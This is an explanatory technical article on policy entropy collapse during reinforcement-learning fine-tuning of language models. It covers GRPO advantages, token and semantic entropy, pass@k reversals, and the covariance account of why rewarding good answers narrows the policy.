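# Policy entropy collapse as an explanation of conservative outputs in RL-tuned language models

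## What do entropy, confidence and conservative output mean here?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is therefore a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens.

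Many developers train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it by RL, which raises the probability of responses that score well. RL usually narrows the policy, so the model samples fewer alternatives, and outputs that were unlikely before RL mostly stop appearing. Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and call a fall towards zero "entropy collapse". A model in this state can look cautious, as if it had learned to avoid anything it was unsure of. Whether that description is right depends partly on what "unsure" refers to.

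### The training loop

In each round of RL fine-tuning, the training program gives the model a prompt and samples several responses. It scores each response and calculates its advantage, which is how far the score is above or below the average for that prompt. Then it adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of above-average responses become more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted model. The model therefore generates its own training data, and responses it never produces don't get scored.

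Training methods differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them with supervised learning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. The RL stage used its predictions as the score.

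Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training models after the text-prediction stage. For a maths problem, the Tülu program extracts the final answer, compares it with the known solution, and gives 10 points for a match and 0 for anything else. Under such a rule, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the text around it is confident or full of doubt, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

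Both methods commonly include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model (often the model before RL). Some RLVR work omits it.

Much of the research on entropy collapse uses one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 of them in the original experiments, and computes the advantage of response *i* from its reward *r*ᵢ:

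*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight responses are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When the checker scores only the final answer, every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so an irrelevant remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question gives no signal in that round. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one round.

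### Measuring the spread

Token entropy describes the next-token distribution at one position:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For example, if only three tokens have nonzero probability, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 nats, for an entropy of 0.80 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options. If training sharpened the distribution to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would drop to 0.11 nats. Always choosing the most probable token would still give the same result, but sampling would choose one of the other two in only 2% of draws, down from 30%.

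Policy entropy, the figure usually found in training logs, is the average token entropy over sampled responses. Papers compute this average differently. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, divide the summed token entropy by the total number of tokens in a group of responses, which gives long responses more weight. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average within each response first. Small differences between papers may therefore come from how they compute the average.

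A more serious ambiguity is that some authors also use "policy entropy" for the entropy over whole responses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it that way, summing over every complete text the model could write. The two quantities differ greatly in scale, because whole-response entropy adds up the token entropies in a response, while token-level policy entropy averages them. If responses run to 1,000 tokens at an average of 0.1 nats per token, the whole-response entropy is about 100 nats, equal to that of a uniform choice among about 10⁴³ texts. A model with low token-level entropy can therefore still produce an enormous number of distinct responses, though most would differ only in wording.

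Entropy over whole responses also combines kinds of variety that a developer would value differently. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) splits it exactly into three parts: uncertainty about whether the response will pass the checker, spread among the responses that pass, and spread among those that fail, with the last two weighted by how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a problem, two correct ones that use different methods and two wrong ones, so its entropy is 1.39 nats. Training could remove both wrong responses and keep both methods, or it could remove one method and one wrong response, leaving an even chance of being wrong. Either change halves the entropy to 0.69 nats, so the total doesn't distinguish between them.

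Semantic entropy measures spread over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it by sampling several answers to a question, grouping the ones that mean the same thing, adding up the probabilities in each group, and applying the entropy formula to the totals. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which they check with a smaller language model. In their worked example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the strings but 0.33 over the meanings, because the two Paris answers form one group with probability 0.9.

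The opposite case, low token entropy with high semantic entropy, arises when the meaning of a long, otherwise predictable sentence depends on one uncertain word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers G12D, a different mutation. If, for illustration, the answer has 20 tokens, with 19 nearly fixed at 0.01 nats each and the letter equally likely to be C or D at 0.69 nats, the average token entropy is 0.04 nats. In a training log, that would look like a nearly deterministic model. But the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two meanings, because the model is guessing which mutation the drug targets.

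Semantic entropy predicts errors better than entropy computed from the probabilities of token sequences, but it is far from perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones across 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and token-sequence entropy scored 0.691, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy detects answers that vary from sample to sample, so it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

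### What "low confidence" can refer to

People use "low-confidence output" to mean at least three things. It may be an output to which the model assigns a low probability. It may be an answer that the model itself rates as probably wrong; one way to get this rating is to show the model its answer and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". Or it may be an answer worded as uncertain, with a "might" or a "probably".

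The wording is the least precise of these. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Language models attach substantially different probabilities to such words than people do, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which finds a persistent gap between the confidence one can recover from a model's token probabilities and the confidence the model puts into words. The review finds the verbal confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence, stated or computed, and how often the model is right. A model can be well calibrated on one kind of confidence and badly on another.

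An invented example shows how these meanings differ. A model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 0.9. In a separate prompt about whether "Sydney" is correct, the same model gives "True" a probability of 0.2. The answer is fluent, highly probable and unhedged, but probably wrong by the model's own estimate. Training that removed only improbable outputs would leave this answer in place, while a model that avoided likely errors would not give it.

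Language models can sometimes be certain of a wrong answer to a question they usually answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose trivia questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different prompt, such as one written as a child asking for help with a school project. The model got some of them wrong. The team measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. *HACK* (2025), a later study of the same phenomenon, reports a range of 9% to 43%.

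So high probability and low semantic entropy can accompany an error even when the model can produce the right answer. The models were fairly small (7 to 27 billion parameters), and one of the two prompts contained mistakes meant to induce errors, so the percentages are not reliable estimates of rates in ordinary use. The experiment shows a gap between probability and correctness. It provides less evidence about how likely the model would have judged its answers to be correct, because none of the three measures involved the model grading its own answers.

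The probability of a piece of text can also differ from confidence in what it says. An odd paraphrase of a well-known fact is an improbable string, but that is no reason to think the fact is wrong. If training has made "I'm not certain, but" the standard opening, that phrase has high probability and low token entropy even though it expresses doubt.

"Conservative output" is also ambiguous. It can mean an output that the model already rated likely, such as the standard method for a maths problem rather than an unusual one. It can also mean an output that hedges or abstains. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults. A fall in entropy is directly relevant to the first meaning, but it implies hedging only if training made hedges likely.

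### Two explanations

Yu and colleagues ask whether a policy that grows more certain in training has learned to avoid errors or has merely lost the ability to explore other correct solutions. "Learned to avoid errors" can mean only that wrong answers have become less probable. The disagreement that matters for conservative outputs is about what causes the policy to avoid errors.

One explanation is that the narrowing is a by-product of the update rule. RL reinforces high-scoring responses that the model already samples, which concentrates the distribution and leaves less variety to sample in the next round. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL fine-tuning, describes this as a feedback loop that ends in collapse. Under this explanation, unlikely outputs disappear because their probability has shrunk, and the model doesn't need to represent them as risky for this to happen.

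The rival explanation is that the model has learned to avoid answers with bad expected consequences. Under this explanation, training would have taught the model to estimate internally how likely an answer is to be wrong and to use that estimate in deciding what to avoid, so its behaviour would change if the consequences did. This explanation rests on the claim about confidence in the title of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

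## How far does entropy fall in RL training, and does performance stall with it?

RLVR runs usually lose most of their policy entropy unless the developers act to prevent it, and most of the loss comes early. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families with several RL algorithms, including GRPO. They set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective held the policy near its starting point. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and then drifted towards zero, while the validation score rose and levelled off. According to *Entropy Collapse*, an online explainer of the paper, the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the performance gain.

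Other teams have measured similar drops. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that entropy fell by nearly 90% under GRPO. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first version of that run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Both values are small because most tokens in a text are nearly certain anyway. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.188 nats means picking the less likely one about 5% of the time, and 0.070 nats means a little over 1%.

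How far entropy falls depends heavily on the training set-up. Petrenko and colleagues found that it fell considerably less with an algorithm that updates only once on each batch of samples than with GRPO, which they ran twice over each batch. They also traced some of the collapse to rounding error. Common training software stores the model's log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, which makes the clipping rule stop increases in probability too early and decreases too late. When they corrected this and switched to a more precise format, entropy rose rapidly in one run instead of collapsing. They conclude that some of the collapse in earlier papers may have been a numerical artefact.

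In some runs entropy rises without any intervention. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) covers small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) trained to act over many steps, for example in a simulated household or web shop. Entropy stayed fairly controlled at first, then rose sharply late in training, after the reward had plateaued. In one case the reward then dropped abruptly. Performance can therefore stall while entropy is rising, so a stall alone does not show that entropy has collapsed.

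A fall in entropy isn't always a problem, since a model that has learned which answers are right should be more certain of them. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes a research agent, therefore diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. But greater certainty can be unfounded. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the runs with the most severe collapse also had the worst calibration.

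### A law relating entropy to performance

Cui and colleagues found that one curve describes how entropy and performance move together in their runs:

*R* = −*a*·exp(*H*) + *b*

*R* is the validation score, *H* is the policy entropy, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the data. The term exp(*H*) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have entropy *H*, so it is the effective number of options per token. The score rises linearly as exp(*H*) falls. At zero entropy only one option remains, so exp(*H*) equals 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a*.

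With invented constants *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, the score would be 26% at 1 nat, 47% at 0.5 nats, 58% at 0.1 nats, and the maximum of 60% at zero entropy. Reducing entropy from 1 nat to 0.9 adds about 5 percentage points, but reducing it from 0.1 to zero adds only 2, so under the law a policy near zero entropy can improve only slightly.

Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 steps of a run and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. For the final maths scores of the Qwen2.5 models, the average error was 0.5%. For a given model size, the constants were about the same whichever RL algorithm the team used. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so the team could extrapolate from small models to larger ones.

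The figures of 73% and 76% nearly follow from the law, so they are not separate support for it. When *H* is small, exp(*H*) is close to a straight line, so losing a given share of the entropy brings roughly the same share of the performance gain. A run that starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero should make 76% of its gain by the time it has lost 73% of its entropy.

A close fit doesn't show that losing entropy caused the gains, or that running out of it caused the stall. Entropy fell throughout these runs while scores rose, and both curves flattened at about the same time. Two quantities that change this way will usually fit some smooth curve whose early part predicts the rest. The update itself is a plausible common cause, because each step moves probability onto responses that passed the checker, which both raises the score and narrows the distribution.

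Deliberately changing the entropy is a better test. When Cui and colleagues restricted the updates that lower entropy most, entropy late in training was more than ten times higher than under plain GRPO, and test scores were better. If the law fixed the relation between entropy and performance, the run that kept its entropy would have lost the gains. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method, and the same model can exceed it when trained differently.

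Within a run, lower entropy goes with a higher score, but He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that runs whose entropy collapsed faster generally ended with worse test results. They started with models that already wrote long chains of reasoning and varied the training settings one at a time. Larger batches and groups made little difference to entropy. Making more updates from the same samples sped up the collapse and lowered the scores. Sampling training responses at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution they are drawn from, gave lower accuracy early on but larger gains in the end.

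That fits the idea that early narrowing reduces later progress, though it doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Extra updates on the same samples also train the model on responses that an older version of the policy generated, and He and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this outdated data.

### How learning stops

The way GRPO computes advantages provides a more direct argument for a link between collapse and stalling. Suppose the training program samples a group of eight responses to a problem. The group gives a signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers, because equal rewards make every advantage zero.

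If each response has a probability *p* = 0.5 of being right, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. At *p* = 0.99, 92% are all right (0.99⁸ = 0.92), so the model can learn from only about one group in 13. Aphale and Liu (2026) make the same point in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* with the expected variance of rewards in a group of size *g*, which is *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*. For a group of eight, it is 0.22 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.009 at *p* = 0.99.

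In GRPO, the training signal becomes rare before it becomes weak. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single wrong answer among seven right ones has an advantage of −2.65, which is still a strong signal, but such groups stop appearing.

Entropy affects how accuracy is distributed over problems. A model that gives nearly the same response eight times will usually get the same reward each time. Suppose two models are both right half the time. If one has a 50% chance on every problem, nearly all of its groups will contain both right and wrong responses. If the other is almost deterministic, always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest, none of its groups will be mixed and it will learn nothing.

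Varied responses can get equal rewards, just as near-identical ones can. If eight quite different solutions are all correct, they produce zero advantages because the training problems are too easy for the model, not because its responses lack variety.

Low entropy also weakens the updates from groups that are still mixed. Sampling a token changes its raw score, which the softmax function converts into a probability, in proportion to one minus that probability. The factor is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 0.02 for one at 0.98, so sampling a token the policy is nearly certain to choose barely changes the policy.

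The remedy for the stall depends on whether the answers in the uniform groups are all right or all wrong. If they are all right, harder problems will restart learning. At the start of each training stage, He et al. removed every problem that the model had always solved in the previous stage. They also dropped groups with zero advantages from the training batches, because these groups add nothing to the reward signal but still contribute to any KL or entropy term in the objective, which can make training unstable.

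The situation is worse when every answer in a group is wrong, which Aphale and Liu observed in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on example solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. More passes raised its accuracy and lowered its entropy. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each version and tested the resulting models on 40 programming problems, measuring pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

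The version with one pass improved from 0.748 at step 50 to 0.824 at step 250. The version with 5.8 passes fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 8.5% to 2%. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and doubling the group size to 16 would still leave 72% without one. Aphale and Liu suggest that once the reward signal had gone, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) and leftover momentum in the optimiser reduced the model's remaining ability.

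The comparison is limited because extra passes through the example solutions change more than entropy. In a second, larger model, the extra passes also didn't push entropy as low or reverse the ranking of the versions. But regardless of this experiment, the arithmetic of uniform groups holds for any algorithm that compares rewards within a group.

### Has the model lost an ability or only stopped using it?

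When an RL-tuned model no longer produces some correct solution, the solution may be gone for practical purposes or just rare. Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, helps distinguish the two cases. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If a model takes a correct path 5% of the time, its pass@64 is 96%. If training reduces that rate to 0.1%, pass@64 drops to 6%, and the model would appear to have lost the ability in a test with 64 samples. Yet its pass@4,096 would still be 98%. Failure at one value of *k* therefore only puts a rough upper limit on how often the model finds the solution.

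The ranking of two models can also reverse as *k* grows. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@128 is practically 100%. If RL raises the success rate to 95% on six of the problems and reduces it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 57% but pass@128 falls to 60%. The tuned model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

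*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. For maths, it compared the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on two sets of maths problems, using a reward that depended only on correctness. The original and trained models got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

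The RL-tuned models scored higher than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. Two other RL-tuned models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on a hard competition set but also fell behind as *k* increased. In one run that Yue and colleagues tracked, average accuracy rose during training while pass@256 declined.

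Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in AIME, the competition behind the hardest of these benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-tuned model did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems that the researchers could judge, and the RL-tuned model for four of six. In these small samples, the base models did not appear to be guessing more than the RL-tuned models.

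They also checked how probable the tuned models' solutions were under the base models, and found that the base models could already generate them. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already generate, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, added new reasoning patterns.

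Yue and colleagues' sampling settings probably make the loss look more complete than it is. They used a temperature of 0.6, which increases the lead of likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the likeliest ones together hold 95% of the probability. Suppose that, at the token where it chooses a method, an RL-tuned model gives one method 90% and another 10%. A temperature of 0.6 reduces the second method to 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes it (most samplers apply the two steps in this order), so it never appears, however many samples are drawn. Yue and colleagues also tried higher temperatures, which weaken the effect, but a 95% cut-off still removes every alternative wherever the favoured token holds at least 95%. A base model loses less because its distribution is flatter.

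The measurements show that the tuned models rarely use some solutions, but not that the models can no longer produce them. Aphale and Liu describe the collapse they report as a drop in how often the model samples correct code, while the range of problems it can solve stays largely intact.

The evidence that RL adds abilities is weaker. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports improvements in pass@*k* even at very large *k* when the advantage includes a term based on entropy. This would suggest new abilities only if the improvement is over the base model, since an improvement over ordinary RL would just show that the term keeps RL from suppressing some existing abilities. The healthy run in Aphale and Liu's experiment improved in pass@10, but only by about three problems out of 40, and ten attempts per problem are too few to show that the model couldn't solve them before training.

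The claim that a solution was "already there" also has a conceptual problem. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so the base model trivially contains every solution. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row and the base model makes each one 10% of the time, it completes the task once in ten billion attempts. RL that raised the success rate on the task to 50% would have created an ability by any practical standard. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on realistic numbers of samples. Their result applies to maths, coding and visual problems that a base model can solve within about a thousand tries, and it is weaker evidence about longer tasks.

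### Do models with more entropy score higher?

The main objection to blaming entropy loss for stalled performance is that training methods that preserve more entropy don't reliably produce better models. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and five variants, most of which change how strongly particular tokens or responses affect the update. They kept everything else the same, with 8,000 training problems, eight responses per problem and one pass through the data.

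The final models with higher entropy were not consistently more accurate. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy but had the highest average accuracy over five maths benchmarks, 27.75%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but averaged only 23.35%. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, KL-Cov came first with 35.72%. The clearest case is GTPO, whose entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, but whose accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was only slightly below GRPO's.

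The table gives MATH500 results in per cent. "Accuracy" is measured on a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. "Strategies kept" is the effective number of distinct correct methods, relative to the model before RL.

| Objective | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
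| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The 7B Clip-Cov figures come from a checkpoint saved before that run broke down. Within 400 steps its accuracy fell to 0.2%. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates in that period had no reward differences to learn from, the same trap that Aphale and Liu describe.

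Noise accounts for part of the disorder in the rankings. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once. On 500 problems, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 3B models, which score between 61.0% and 65.4%, are hard to separate. The five-benchmark average is noisier because it gives each of the two 30-problem AIME sets as much weight as MATH500. These results show that a model whose entropy has collapsed doesn't have to score badly, but they can't rule out a moderate relation between entropy and accuracy.

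GTPO's pass@64, unlike its accuracy, fell below that of the untrained models, by 7.2 points at 3B and 5.2 points at 7B, the largest drop at either size. The other objectives stay within about 2 points of the starting model, and at 3B four of them are slightly above it. On these problems, the reversal that Yue and colleagues found is therefore small or absent at *k* = 64 except where entropy nearly vanished. A user who asks for one answer would hardly notice the loss, because the most probable answer remains even when the alternatives have disappeared.

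Yu and colleagues explain the loose relation between entropy and accuracy by distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty that training can remove. They separate failed responses from successful ones, and divide the entropy of successful responses with valid reasoning into variation in solution strategy and variation in how the same strategy is written out. For example, a model might solve a geometry problem sometimes with coordinates and sometimes with similar triangles. Training could settle on one standard wording for each method, or drop one of the methods. Both changes lower the entropy, but only the second leaves the model with fewer correct ways to solve the problem.

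Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. The difference remained between right and wrong answers to the same questions, and for ten of the models it was clearly larger than chance. Average entropy can therefore fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. For example, if wrong answers averaged 0.4 nats per token and right ones 0.2, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% would lower the average from 0.32 to 0.24 nats, a fall of 25%, even if neither kind of answer became less varied. Higher accuracy alone could not produce a 73% fall unless wrong answers had nearly four times the entropy of right ones, so in the large collapses the answers themselves must also have become less varied.

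Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and used the entropy over the groups to compute an effective number of strategies. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as 1.38, so a model that moved from the first pattern to the second would have kept 69% of its breadth. Every RL-tuned model lost some breadth, from 0.1% to 16%, and models that kept more tended to have higher pass@64. The two rankings matched exactly at 7B, but there were only five models. The team used another model to judge whether the reasoning was valid, and didn't measure how much of the fall came from wording.

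Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy over the whole training run predicts performance better than final entropy does. Runs that differed in entropy only in the last steps scored about the same, while runs with low entropy throughout did worse. This makes sense if entropy matters because it determines which responses the model learns from. A model that explored for most of its training and narrowed only at the end would already have learned from a wide range of responses.

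Petrenko and colleagues correlate test accuracy with the entropy accumulated up to each checkpoint. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a running total can only grow during training, and accuracy usually grows too. Their comparison between algorithms is more informative. Preserving entropy had a clearer advantage on AppWorld, where a model has to complete tasks by operating simulated apps, than on AIME problems. They suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained the models heavily for AIME-style maths, so RL only had to sharpen solutions the models knew, whereas AppWorld required them to discover new ones. This may also explain why Yu and colleagues, who tested only maths, saw so little loss of accuracy.

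Petrenko and colleagues also took models that had finished RL on one of these tasks and trained them on the other, with three runs for each method. The GRPO models, which had lost most of their entropy, learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept their entropy learned it considerably better, whichever task came first.

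## Why does rewarding good answers lower entropy?

An RL update lowers the policy's entropy when it raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and increases entropy when it favours rare ones. Entropy usually falls because a pretrained model's likely answers are right more often than its unlikely ones, so most of the reward goes to answers the model was already likely to give.

### The entropy change in one update

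The softmax function turns each token's raw score, or logit, *z*ₐ into a probability:

*π*(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ) / Σ exp(*z*)

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues adapt an earlier derivation of how a small change in the logits affects entropy. Raising the logit of token *a* changes the entropy at a rate of −*π*(*a*)·(log *π*(*a*) + *H*). Because the average of log *π* under the policy is −*H*, the bracket measures how far the token's log-probability lies above the average. Multiplying each rate by that token's logit change Δ*z* and adding up over the vocabulary gives a covariance:

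Δ*H* ≈ −Σ *π*(*a*)·(log *π*(*a*) + *H*)·Δ*z*ₐ = −Cov(log *π*, Δ*z*)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. So entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small steps. It holds whatever caused the logits to change.

The training algorithm determines Δ*z*. Policy gradient moves the logits in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, which changes each one by *η*·*π*(*a*)·*A*(*a*), where *η* is the learning rate and *A* the advantage. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of the logits. This removes the factor *π*(*a*), so each logit changes by *η*·*A*(*a*). The two versions of the result are:

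- Policy gradient: Δ*H* ≈ −*η*·Cov(log *π*, *πA*)
- Natural policy gradient: Δ*H* ≈ −*η*·Cov(log *π*, *A*)

Developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it is slow to compute. Cui and colleagues still apply its formula to GRPO-style algorithms, arguing that these also limit how far the distribution moves in one step.

Three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the most likely token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. A natural-gradient step with *η* = 0.5 then changes the logits by 0.15, −0.35 and −0.35. The probabilities become 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and entropy drops to 0.64 nats, close to the 0.65 predicted by the covariance formula.

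If only the rarest token earns the reward, its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and entropy increases to 0.88 nats. The table also includes two cases with a single bad token, which earns nothing while the other two earn 1.

| Token and outcome | Probabilities after the step | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token is the only good one | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Likeliest token is the only bad one | 0.59, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.94 |
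| Rarest token is the only good one | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Rarest token is the only bad one | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.73 |

Entropy falls in two of the four cases: when a likely token does well and when a rare token does badly. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that the boundary between "likely" and "rare" is a probability of exp(−*H*). In this example the boundary is 0.45, so the middle token counts as rare, and rewarding only that token raises entropy to 0.87 nats.

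Plain policy gradient makes the effects more unequal, because it scales each logit change by the token's probability. With the same *η*, rewarding only the most likely token lowers entropy by 0.050 nats, while rewarding only the least likely token raises it by 0.016 nats.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

Real training estimates an advantage only for the sampled token, not for every token in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues work out the first-order effect on entropy of reinforcing a single sampled token. In the three-token example, per unit of *η* times advantage, reinforcing the most likely token lowers entropy by 0.14 nats, and reinforcing either of the others raises it by about 0.33 nats. Zhang and colleagues argue that entropy is easier to lower than to raise because the policy samples likely tokens more often.

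The higher frequency of likely tokens can't by itself explain a steady decline in entropy. The most likely token comes up 70% of the time but has a smaller effect each time, so the two contributions roughly cancel (0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.3 × 0.33). They cancel exactly for any distribution if every token gets the same advantage. To first order, then, entropy falls only if likely tokens also tend to get higher advantages, although clipping can change entropy even when rewards are random.

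A well-calibrated model meets that condition because each token's expected reward equals its probability. The covariance between log *π* and *π* can't be negative, since log *π* rises with *π*. Suppose the model takes a natural-gradient step at each of many positions like the one in the example, each with one right token. Entropy drops by 0.16 nats in 70% of them and rises by about 0.07 in the rest, for an average fall of 0.09.

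For entropy to rise on average, the most likely token, which has a probability of 70%, would have to be correct in fewer than about 31% of cases. Rewarding correct answers therefore raises entropy only where the model is badly overconfident.

Cui and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy dropped fastest, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy problems than for hard ones, as expected if the model's preferences predict correctness less well on hard problems.

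Other tests have given mixed results. Yu and colleagues found that the covariance formula predicted the direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs. But if entropy fell in most of those intervals, always predicting a fall would also score well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak rank correlations between the covariance of log-probability with advantage and the measured change in entropy.

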